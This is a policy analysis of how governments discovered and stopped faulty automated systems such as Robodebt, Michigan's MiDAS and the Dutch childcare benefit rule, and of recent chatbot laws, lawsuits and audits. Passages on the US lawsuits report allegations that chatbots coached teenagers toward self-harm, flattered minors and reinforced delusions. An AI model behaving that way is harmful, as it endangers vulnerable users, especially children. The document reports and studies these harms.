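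The government's lawyer gave the earliest relevant warning in 2009, when he advised officials to judge each case individually. He saw room for partial repayment, though he also thought the strict reading of the law was arguable. The tax authority chose the strict reading and asked the courts to confirm it. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it for years, which left parents with very little chance of winning on appeal.

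In 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry also warned that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents whose childcare provider had misled them, and parents wrote to the minister. In March 2017 a senior adviser inside the tax authority recommended compensating one group of parents, but managers neither followed the advice nor passed it to the responsible minister. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families from the same group. Ministers accepted that this case had gone badly but assumed it was the only one.

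They changed their minds only after outside pressure. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the affair to wide attention in September 2018, and some MPs kept asking questions. By June 2019 the responsible minister understood that the tax authority had wrongly treated the parents as suspected fraudsters. In October he and a colleague decided to introduce proportionate repayments, and two weeks later the Council of State abandoned its reading of the law. The government stepped down after the parliamentary report, as the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service* records.

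### How long each system lasted

The Robodebt dates below follow the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in counting from the first pilot in April 2015. The date for press coverage in Michigan comes from FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), in which the station refers in April 2016 to a year of its own reports. The Dutch dates are for the all-or-nothing rule, which predates the risk model.

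| System | Start | First documented warning | First major press coverage | End | From warning to end | From press to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | April 2015 | November 2014 | December 2016 | November 2019 | 60 months | 35 months |
| MiDAS fraud findings | October 2013 | April 2014 | About April 2015 | August 2015 | 16 months | About 4 months |
| Dutch all-or-nothing rule | 2009 | 2009 | September 2018 | October 2019 | About 10 years | 13 months |

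In Michigan and the Netherlands, most of the delay in stopping the faulty systems came before the press took an interest. The Dutch rule was in use for roughly nine years before it received publicity and about one year afterward. This fits the idea that officials neglect systems the public does not see, but lawyers and courts were also active in the final months, and we cannot tell from the timing whether they or the press mattered most.

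Public attention was not enough to stop Robodebt, even when it focused on the right fault. The system ran for 25 months between the first warning and heavy press coverage, then for another 35 months after that coverage began. Critics were already attacking its use of income averaging in the first weeks of coverage.

The cases also cast doubt on relying on standing institutions for oversight. The royal commission found that the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal work all failed to hinder Robodebt. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld the rule. The Australian Ombudsman arguably couldn't supervise properly because it lacked reliable information, and the royal commission recommended a legal duty on departments to help its investigations. Lack of information doesn't excuse the Dutch court, which had the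 parents' cases in front of it.

These agencies expected to save money by keeping their faulty systems running, unlike a trading firm with a faulty algorithm. The Dutch tax authority received €25 million for extra checks in 2013 on condition that it recovered the same sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. An official who proposed fewer repayment demands would have created a budget shortfall.

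### Why so few people saw a pattern

Hundreds of thousands of people knew that a government agency was demanding money from them, but each had a separate debt, with its own dates and amount, and no obvious reason to think that a stranger's letter came from the same error. Many people noticed a problem but could not tell what had caused it, so their complaints took a long time to become a public issue.

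Community Legal Centres Australia reports that Robodebt notices did not explain why or how a debt had arisen. Some people never saw the first letter because the department sent it to an old address. Others logged on and confirmed their annual pay, which was correct, without learning that the department would divide it into fortnights to calculate a debt. People who received these debts could reasonably have concluded that they had made a mistake years before.

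Officials also had trouble seeing the pattern, or at least said they did. Dutch ministers heard about parents through cases named after particular childcare agencies, and treated each as a separate incident. When ministers changed, the handover files barely mentioned the subject. In Michigan, several judges identified the same data fault in different hearings, but each judge's job was to decide a single appeal. Only the state agency was a party to all of these cases, and it had the least interest in connecting them.

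Stigma made it harder to complain. Some Australians who needed old payslips were reluctant to ask a former employer for them because they would have to reveal that they had claimed benefits. The Parliament of Australia's account of the Senate inquiry begins with a speaker who condemns welfare cheats before asking for fair treatment of people who were overpaid by accident. People who complain about a wrong credit score or a cancelled flight seldom have to say first that they are not criminals.

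The accusation also made officials less likely to believe a complaint. Dutch ministers repeatedly assumed that the parents they heard about were involved in fraud, so evidence that a policy was hurting these parents could look like evidence that it was working. Fire-alarm oversight has this weakness for any system that detects cheating, because people who cheated will deny it, and that gives officials an excuse to disregard denials from people who didn't.

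Welfare received plenty of public attention, but most of it fell on claimants. Scott Morrison, Australia's social services minister when the government approved Robodebt, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", though the royal commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was tiny. In the Netherlands, after news broke in 2013 that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to obtain housing and healthcare benefits, the government tightened checks on benefits generally, including childcare. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a second parliamentary inquiry accused MPs and the press of creating a "hype" about fraud. Publicity therefore contributed to the harsher treatment of Dutch parents five years before it helped to end the scandal.

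### Sixty-one systems that governments dropped

Three notorious scandals are a poor sample, but Redden and colleagues identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. They did most of the research in 2020, studied 12 of the cases in detail and interviewed 23 people. Of the 61 systems, more than half were in policing and law, and 12 were in welfare and benefits.

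Of the 61 systems, 31 were already in use when the authorities stopped them, nine ended after a pilot, and three ended during development. The other 18 were banned or placed under a moratorium in advance, and many of these involved facial recognition. Among the 31 in use, 17 cancellations involved critical or investigative media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge, so at least four involved both. The researchers recorded no such coverage for 14 of the 31, so the press was often involved but does not seem to have been essential.

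Across all 61, the researchers counted these influences most often:

| Influence on the decision | Systems | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Official doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |

The shares overlap because several influences could contribute to stopping one system. The full list, which includes less common influences, averages about 2.4 per system. The most common was officials' concern that the system did not work, which is perhaps more encouraging than if it had been a newspaper exposé. Still, officials may have begun to doubt a system because of the criticism. It is also easier for an agency to announce that a system was ineffective than that it was unlawful.

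Nine of the 19 cases classed as legal action were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, so about ten involved lawsuits, formal complaints or similar action. Six of the 19 concerned welfare, which is half of all the welfare systems in the study. Claimants who could not get an agency's attention may have had more success in court, if someone was willing to represent them.

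### The systems missing from the study

The harder problem is that the researchers found their cases by asking experts and searching the media, government documents and organisations' websites. A system that made the news was therefore much more likely to be listed than one that an agency quietly switched off.

This could greatly exaggerate the importance of the press. If governments cancelled 200 systems, 40 after critical coverage and 160 without any, a search that found 90% of the publicised cases and 10% of the unpublicised ones would turn up 36 and 16. Coverage would appear in 69% of the cases found, but in only 20% of all cancellations. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a gap of this kind is quite plausible. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and say part of their aim was to learn what was easy to find in public.

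A study of cancellations also leaves out systems that survived. To learn whether coverage leads to cancellation, researchers would need to know how many systems drew criticism and kept running. Robodebt was still running in 2018, after more than a year of bad publicity, so a study done then would have left it out. Studying cancellations also provides little information about systems that agencies repaired and kept. MiDAS counts as cancelled because the automatic fraud findings ended, although the state kept using the software with human checks.

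So the study is good evidence that governments drop automated systems for a mixture of reasons, and that the press and the courts are often involved. It can't be used to estimate the chance that a faulty system will be caught, because that would require a list of systems drawn up before anyone knew which of them would fail.

### A quicker discovery in 2025

A more recent British case went much faster. In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because Home Office travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. Many had only been on holiday. Some parents in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, crossing a land border where nobody records arrivals, so the data showed only their departure.

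The Guardian and The Detail, a Belfast news site, reported the errors that autumn, within weeks of the first complaints. HMRC apologised, reviewed the cases and agreed to check payroll records before stopping anyone's payments, since a parent still paying tax through a British employer has probably not emigrated.

The families had several advantages over the victims of Robodebt. HMRC stopped their money at once and told them why. The reason was plainly false, and they could prove it by being at home. Because of the Dublin route, people in one small region also had the same experience, which a local reporter could recognise. Child benefit goes to most families with children, so there is less shame in claiming it. It is impossible to tell from one case which of these mattered most, but none of them required the public to have already heard of the software.

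## What oversight has the visibility of chatbots brought?

People who talk to a chatbot can keep a copy of what it told them. If something goes badly wrong, a parent, a lawyer or a reporter can read the conversation. Robodebt claimants, by contrast, could not see how the software had averaged their income. Officials have reacted to chatbots within days or months, but most of their measures deal with harms that had already been in the news, and nearly all apply only to conversations.

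### How quickly officials reacted

On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The order followed "vast media coverage" of the service, according to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*. It also came ten days after a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The authority's later decision, Garante Privacy (2024), gives as further grounds that some of ChatGPT's answers about people were false and that the service did not check users' ages, although it was meant for people over 13.

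The authority gave OpenAI until 30 April to comply, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that the authority let the service return after OpenAI promised a more prominent privacy policy and a form Europeans could use to opt out of having their data used in training.

In the US, bereaved families acted before regulators did. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Other families then sued too. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide that year, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

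That same month, Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) describes a letter that 44 attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, sent to 12 AI companies. The attorneys general objected that Meta had allowed its assistants to flirt with children as young as eight. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots, which hold continuing, personal conversations, and how they limited harm to young users.

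| Event | Official response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data breach, March 2023 | Italian order | 10 days |
| Report on Meta's rules, August 2025 | Letter from attorneys general | 11 days |
| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | FTC inquiry | 16 days |
| Garcia lawsuit, October 2024 | California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 | About 12 months |
| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | California's second, SB 1119 | Just over 12 months |

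These intervals are not directly comparable with the 35 months between heavy press coverage of Robodebt and the scheme's end, because sending a letter or opening an inquiry is much easier than stopping a system. The FTC must also have begun preparing its orders before the Raines sued. Still, a year is quick for a new law. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) dates the first California act to 13 October 2025, and the act took effect on 1 January 2026.

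### Twelve states, then a wave of lawsuits

By late 2026 chatbots had become a common subject for US state legislatures. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states during the year. Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by 1 September, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

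California and New York then went further. On 10 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. On 28 October Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, who was campaigning for re-election, signed a ban on 12 "unsafe" features in chatbots used by under-18s.

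Between these two laws, on 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI still tells the public it is safe. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that the company will keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

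Both parties have taken part in overseeing chatbots. The California Senate passed its version of SB 1119 by 39 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued are Republicans.

### What the laws require

Tobey and colleagues identify four common duties in the twelve laws. They differ a good deal in how easily an outsider could discover a breach:

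| Duty | Which of the twelve | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the user is talking to an AI | All | Anyone can open the chatbot and look |
| Have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | All | A tester tries it, or a user in crisis gets no help |
| Protect minors | All except New York and Rhode Island | A child, parent or lawyer produces the conversation |
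| Do not pose as a mental health professional | Several | Anyone can ask the chatbot about its qualifications |

Washington requires companies to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Colorado also restricts chatbots from posing as lawyers or dietitians. Connecticut has a stricter rule for children, which bars a company from offering them a companion chatbot at all if it could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

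New York's October law fills the gap in the state's protection of minors. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) forbids a chatbot from telling minors that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with them, flattering them, or encouraging secrecy. It also forbids using information about a minor's health that is more than 12 hours old or comes from an earlier session.

Read literally, this last ban could do harm. A chatbot told about a child's nut allergy on Monday could not take it into account when suggesting a recipe on Tuesday. More seriously, it might have to ignore suicidal thoughts the child had mentioned the day before, even though the Colorado, Georgia and Oregon laws treat repeated signs of crisis as a reason to do more. California also switches off a chatbot's long-term memory for children by default, but makes an exception for information needed to keep them safe.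 New York's attorney general can issue rules, which may fix the problem.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, has a broader objection to the New York law. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), she questions where normal responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For instance, it is hard to say how warmly a chatbot may praise a pupil's essay before the praise counts as flattery. One would expect this weakness from Gormley's hearing room politics, in which a popular measure can pass before anyone has worked out exactly what it should forbid.

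### Which measures look for faults?

Most of these duties depend on people raising complaints ("fire alarms"). A state can require a crisis protocol without sending anyone to check that it works. The company monitors its users' conversations, but that is not oversight as defined here, because no outside authority does the checking. New York's attorney general must run a website for complaints about unsafe chatbots, and California's must set up something similar by January 2028. These will help people who already suspect a problem.

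Complaints should work better for chatbots than for benefits decisions, because an official can easily confirm that a chatbot left out a disclosure or falsely claimed to be a therapist. Long private conversations with children are harder to check. A child who has come to depend on a chatbot may not see anything wrong, and a parent may read the messages only after a tragedy.

Adam's Law comes closest to a police patrol. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), companies that let children use a companion chatbot must, from July 2027, assess its risks before releasing it. They must look for financial harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination as well as physical and psychological harm, so the assessment could reveal problems that have never made the news. Larger companies must also pay for an independent audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. If a company's assessment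 shows that a major change would increase the risk to children, the company needs an audit before releasing that change.

The auditors are private firms. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes companion legislation that creates a state registry for them. Each company chooses and pays its auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has adopted suitable policies and followed them, and can do this without reading a random sample of conversations.

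The audit takes place without a complaint or incident to trigger it, but the attorney general normally receives only a summary prepared by the company. To see the full report, the attorney general needs a specific reason ("for cause"), and the company may redact trade secrets. In UK air traffic control, by contrast, the aviation authority's own inspectors chose which software changes to audit.

Earlier, tougher versions of the bill would have required yearly audits, sent every report to the attorney general and made the attorney general publish an annual account of them. They would also have allowed families to seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company as well as compensate its victims. The final act does not mention punitive damages, although families can still seek actual damages, legal costs, court orders and any other relief the court thinks proper. It also exempts companies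 with annual revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032. That exemption probably covers most specialist companion services, the kind of service the first lawsuits were about.

Something similar happened in New York. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft let private individuals sue for punitive damages, but the version Hochul signed leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The drafts don't show who obtained these changes, and some may have been sensible compromises. Even so, they fit a modest version of Culpepper's theory. Public attention made it hard for business to prevent a law, but few voters were likely to follow an argument about who receives an audit report.

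### The same model outside the conversation

All twelve laws regulate software that holds a continuing conversation with a user, and every law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots used for business purposes. New York's October law exempts customer service chatbots that cannot discuss anything else, and any system a business uses for "internal purposes or employee productivity". *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes similar exceptions in California for customer service and for chatbots that employers provide to their staff.

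Suppose a teenager and an insurance company use the same language model. The teenager asks it for advice about a friend, so the developer must disclose that the model is an AI and have a crisis protocol. The insurer uses it to screen 10,000 claims overnight for suspicious ones. Claimants never talk to the model, and those whose claims it flags may only notice that their money is late. None of the twelve laws requires the insurer to tell them that it used a model, or to check how often the model is wrong.

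Much of this exemption is reasonable, because legislators wrote these laws to deal with manipulation and dependence. An insurer's sorting software doesn't need to refer users to a suicide hotline or remind them to take a break, and rules against flattery wouldn't help a claimant whose file the software had misread. The exemption becomes a problem only if people take the number of chatbot laws as evidence that AI in general is under control.

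Other laws may still cover the insurer. For example, a US lender that used the same model to refuse a loan would have to send an adverse action notice. Legislators can also regulate less visible uses while working on chatbots. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that on 30 September Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. Colorado and the EU were also changing their broader AI rules that year.

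California's federation of labour unions sponsored the state's employment law, and the main business lobby opposed it. Workers are better represented than most benefit claimants, because a union can collect cases from many workplaces and argue about a system that few individual employees have noticed.

### Has enforcement followed?

There has been little time to enforce the new laws. New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025, and the Business Council objected to a second one partly because the attorney general had not yet had a chance to enforce the first. Most of the duties in Adam's Law start in July 2027. To prepare for enforcement, Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules in August 2026.

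The biggest cases of 2026 use much older laws. The eight states are suing under general consumer protection statutes, which forbid companies to mislead the public about a dangerous product. Only three of them (Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) have passed companion chatbot laws, and none of those laws was in force when the states sued. Florida, which is also not among the twelve states that have passed such laws, filed the first state suit against OpenAI on 1 June (Florida Attorney General, 2026).

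*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, traces the states' strategy to New Mexico, which used the same kind of law against Meta and won $942 million in penalties and other relief. It also reports that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI and that private claimants have brought dozens of suits.

This supports the view that existing institutions matter more than new statutes. State attorneys general already had lawyers, investigators and broad powers. Publicity drew their attention to chatbots, as it drew the New York regulator's attention to the Apple Card, which it then investigated.

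No court has yet decided whether the eight states are right. OpenAI is likely to argue that the US Constitution protects ChatGPT's output as speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis. The Character.AI lawsuits did not resolve these questions, because Character.AI and its co-defendant Google had settled several of the cases by early 2026, as the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* notes. Settlements may compensate families, but they leave other companies without a ruling on what the law requires.

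The states are also asking for changes to ChatGPT itself. One request, which goes well beyond conversations with children, is to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. A consumer protection case probably won't settle whether such models should be developed, but the request shows how a complaint about a visible product can lead officials to examine the technology behind it.

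In Italy, the emergency order achieved more than the long investigation that followed. The order got the authority its changes to ChatGPT within weeks, while the press was watching. The investigation led the authority to fine OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and order it to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended that decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, after almost three years of legal procedure. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts only one fine over generative AI in Europe, which is no longer in force.

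### Proportionate, or led by headlines?

One argument for giving chatbots priority is that the harm can be severe and irreversible. Children have died, and some of the software involved talked to them directly, for long periods, with no adult present. A chatbot's company can also change how it behaves for every user at once. Reacting to individual cases also makes sense when errors are rare but terrible, since even a large random audit would probably miss them.

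The number of known deaths, however, can't show how much chatbots add to the risk. Suppose that 10 million teenagers use them and that 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 1,000 of those users would die in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some would have confided in a chatbot beforehand. A company can still be at fault in a particular case, such as when its chatbot gave a child advice on self-harm. But legislators need research on many users, not just reports of individual deaths, to know whether a rule will save lives.

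OpenAI's figures have a similar limitation, because an average doesn't show how much time the heaviest users spend. The company says teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. Adam's Law sets a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change, so it would not affect a typical user. It might help the few who talk to a chatbot for most of the evening.

There is also plenty of evidence that legislators were responding to particular stories. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) cites "several high-profile incidents" as a reason to act. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that when Hochul signed the New York law, she shared a letter from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had died. Legislators may reasonably learn from such cases, but they risk writing rules around the details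 of the most recent one.

Both accounts seem partly right, but the severity of the harm alone cannot explain the speed of the response. The Robodebt royal commission also heard about suicides, yet that scheme ran for almost three years after the press began reporting on it. The difference is probably due in part to the transcripts that the families in the chatbot cases could show a reporter or a judge.

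## Does visibility lead to scrutiny, backlash or complacency?

Publicity about children and chatbots led California to require independent audits, which may find nothing wrong, and New York to ban features that legislators had already decided were unsafe. People may also get so used to a well-known system that they check it less.

Scrutiny here means that someone with the power to act gathers evidence on how a system works, and that the evidence could count for or against the system. New York's inquiry into the Apple Card was scrutiny even though it cleared the bank of discrimination. Backlash is pressure to restrict or withdraw a system without waiting for such evidence. People may have good reasons for backlash even before anyone has studied the system. Complacency means that people start checking a system less when its performance doesn't justify doing so. If newspapers lose interest after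 an agency fixes its software, that alone is not complacency.

### What one scandal did to public opinion

*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports the most direct test of how voters react to a technology scandal. The experiment tests whether news of wrongdoing makes voters want more regulation and care more about getting it, an early step in Culpepper's theory that business loses influence when voters pay attention.

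In March 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked people in France, Germany, the UK and the US about their politics and their views on technology companies. Ten days later it invited them back and randomly assigned each person one of two articles to read. One described Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through an app. The other was a neutral piece about a familiar retailer, such as Office Depot in the US or Next in the UK. Both surveys were completed by 3,986 people, roughly 1,000 in each country.

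Respondents then rated four statements, such as that governments should regulate technology companies more even if this meant fewer inventions like the iPhone. On the resulting five-point scale, the scandal article raised support for regulation in every country, by 0.32 points in the US and 0.10 in the UK. The US increase is equivalent to about one in three Americans moving up a point and the rest not changing. People also said the issue mattered more to them personally, by 0.44 points on average. In Germany and the US, they were more willing to take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, but their willingness showed no clear change in France or the UK.

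The reaction did not depend on political orientation. Among centrists and conservatives who received the scandal article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36% before reading it to 50% afterwards. Among progressives, it rose from 53% to 63%. These percentages compare the same people before and after, not readers of the two articles, so some of the rise could have come from answering the questions a second time. The differences in points are better evidence of the article's effect.

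Anger seems to explain much of the effect. The article raised anger by 1.58 points on average, and Culpepper and colleagues estimate that anger accounts for more than 99% of the changes in opinion. That figure is not reliable enough to take literally, because they assigned the articles at random but not the anger, so the estimate may include the effects of anything else the article changed, such as how much readers knew. The published coefficients also imply a smaller share for personal importance, unless the estimates come from differently specified models. Multiplying 1.58 points of anger by 0.194 gives about 0.31, roughly 70% of the 0.44-point rise.

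The article raised support for regulation more among people with little initial anger at technology companies (0.32 points) than among those with a lot (0.13 points). Those who came to care more about the issue had also started with less trust in government and little intention of taking part in politics. If that holds outside a survey, a scandal could rouse some of the people least likely to complain on their own.

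The experiment can't show whether voters wanted scrutiny or backlash, since they could want more regulation in either case. But the role of anger may point to backlash. Culpepper and colleagues cite earlier research finding that angry people are keen to correct an injustice and less inclined to look for information on the other side. Anger is therefore more useful for getting a law passed than for working out what the law should require.

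The study has other limitations. It used one famous scandal that was already five years old, and the article mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may itself have annoyed readers. It measured attitudes and intentions soon after people had read a whole article, not votes months later or new laws. The scandal also involved a company. Culpepper and colleagues expect corporate scandals to cross party lines because politicians of every party can condemn the firm, whereas a faulty welfare system usually has a minister whose party wants to defend it. The results are therefore a better guide to a scandal at a credit bureau than to a government scandal like Robodebt.

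### Whether officials act on the news

It is hard to tell whether coverage changes what officials do, because a serious failure would tend to attract both reporters and inspectors even if coverage had no effect. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, addressed this by using competing news unrelated to the disasters.

One study examined about 5,000 natural disasters outside the US between 1968 and 2002. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. US network news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the evening broadcasts had covered a similar Indian storm. The US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, which released aid.

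The same thing happened across the whole set of disasters. When the top three stories on the evening news took up an extra 2.4 minutes, a disaster was about 4 percentage points less likely to be covered and 3 points less likely to receive relief. Dividing 3 by 4 suggests that coverage was decisive for about three-quarters of the disasters that went uncovered because of a busy news day. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate the share at around 70% in their full analysis, with a wide margin of error. For disasters in general, they think coverage raised the chance of relief by at most 16 points, because many disasters were either too severe to ignore or too small to qualify, regardless of coverage.

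Coverage was also a poor guide to need. By their estimate, a drought had to kill 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on the news. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in a more recent set of 135 million news articles from 123 countries, where earthquakes, accidents and wildfires attracted more attention than floods and droughts. A benefits system that slightly underpays people for years resembles a drought more than an earthquake, so it would probably get little coverage for the harm it does.

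Deciding to give disaster relief is easier than most decisions about automated systems. At the time, a disaster declaration let the head of the US mission spend up to $25,000 immediately, with more possible later. Stopping Robodebt meant giving up most of a large budget saving and admitting that earlier debts were wrong. The study is therefore most relevant to officials' quick, inexpensive responses, such as opening an inquiry into chatbots, and less relevant to what happens once an inquiry threatens somebody's budget.

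Publicity can also change how organisations behave even if officials do nothing further. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects US workplaces. From 2009, OSHA generally issued a press release if a firm's penalty exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Firms just above the cutoff probably resemble those just below it, so any later difference between them is likely to be due to the publicity.

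After a press release, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much. However, the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), reports that firms improved only where unions were strong. Employers seem to have feared their workers' response to the news more than the embarrassment.

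OSHA publicised violations that its inspectors had already found, so scrutiny came before publicity, and each press release spread the effect of an inspection. A privacy regulator that fined one housing organisation for faulty selection software might similarly persuade others to check theirs. But applicants such as Jason, the Dutch man whom software wrongly dropped from selection, have nothing like a union, so Johnson's result gives no strong reason to expect the same response.

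### England's exam grades in 2020

A clear case of backlash against an algorithm happened in England in August 2020. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to arrange grades without them. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have earned and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual knew some teachers were more generous than others, so it used a statistical model to bring each school's grades closer to its past results.

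Suppose a school's past results suggest that two of its 20 chemistry pupils should get an A, but their teacher submits five As. The model gives an A to the pupils ranked first and second, and the next three get a B however good their work was. The real model also took account of pupils' earlier attainment, but people found this use of rankings and past results hardest to accept. More than a third of A-level pupils got a lower grade than their teachers had submitted, according to Anders, Macmillan and colleagues, who later surveyed young people about it.

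On 12 August, in its *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020), Ofqual called its approach the fairest available in the circumstances. Pupils received their A-level results the next day. On 17 August, Ofqual abandoned the model and accepted the teachers' grades instead, as the official guidance *Cancellation of GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2020* records. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also dropped the different models they had used.

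This was backlash in the sense used here, because nobody had shown in those four days that the model worked worse than Ofqual intended. Two weeks later, Ofqual (2020) maintained in a statement to MPs that the model had operated as planned. Its analysis found that the attainment gap between richer and poorer pupils had not widened, and that top-grade pupils in disadvantaged areas had done relatively better under the model than under teachers' grades. In Ofqual's earlier consultation, 89% of respondents had agreed with the aims of the approach.

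But there were good reasons to reject the grades. Ofqual estimated that a problem with how the model graded bright pupils at schools with poor past results affected about 0.2% of grades. Ofqual could not tell in advance which grades to change, so it relied on appeals to correct them. Pupils could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was little use to those who had lost a university place by then. The model also could not handle very small classes, so their pupils tended to get more generous grades, which helped private schools in particular.

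Earlier scrutiny might have exposed some of this. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of all four UK models, found that the exam regulators had done little human review of individual results before releasing them. They had published the full technical details only on results day and not shown the methods to a wide enough range of statisticians. The review called the concerns about pupils whose results differed sharply from their teachers' predictions "predictable". It did not conclude that a better model would have satisfied people, and Ofqual doubted that any model could have. Pupils objected to receiving a grade without a chance to show what they could do in an exam.

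The replacement, teachers' grades, also had serious faults and caused substantial grade inflation. In the survey by Anders and colleagues, pupils with a graduate parent were 17 percentage points more likely than others to say their teachers' grades were better than the calculated ones. The gap was still 15 points after allowing for earlier attainment and other differences, though only 300 respondents had been due to take A-levels. The University of Cambridge's *Pandemic grade inflation strengthened university prospects* reports that teachers' grades helped private school pupils disproportionately, but also improved the prospects of disadvantaged applicants.

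Rejecting the calculated grades therefore seems defensible, but the choice of replacement looks hurried. Officials had the teachers' grades on file and could issue them almost immediately. Several education charities supported the change as the "least worst option", according to *How might Ofqual have avoided this turmoil?*, an article from the higher education think tank HEPI. University places were at stake that week, which left no time to design a better replacement.

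The reversal lasted. When exams were cancelled again in 2021, the education secretary promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation feared that the affair would deter other public bodies from using useful models, but UK public services later adopted more AI tools, so the wider effect seems to have been limited.

Ofqual (2026) confirmed in January that an AI system still may not determine a student's exam mark on its own. The rule comes from a policy that Ofqual (2024) published in April 2024 and updated in July 2026. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice for teachers of deaf children, describes the regulator's approach as unchanged.

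People who sell or use the technology are now pushing in the other direction. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that regulation should develop with the evidence and not hold back progress. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated human marks more than 91% of the time and passed uncertain answers to a person. Ofqual's rule would not necessarily prevent this kind of marking. It is also unclear whether the 2020 affair led to the rule, since marking an answer a pupil has written is quite different from predicting a grade for an exam that never took place.

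### Early bans on police facial recognition

Facial recognition differs from exam grading in that several US cities banned it before their police used it much. In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to stop city departments, including the police, from using it. Boston and other cities followed. The San Francisco police had stopped testing the technology in 2017, so the ban changed little for them at the time.

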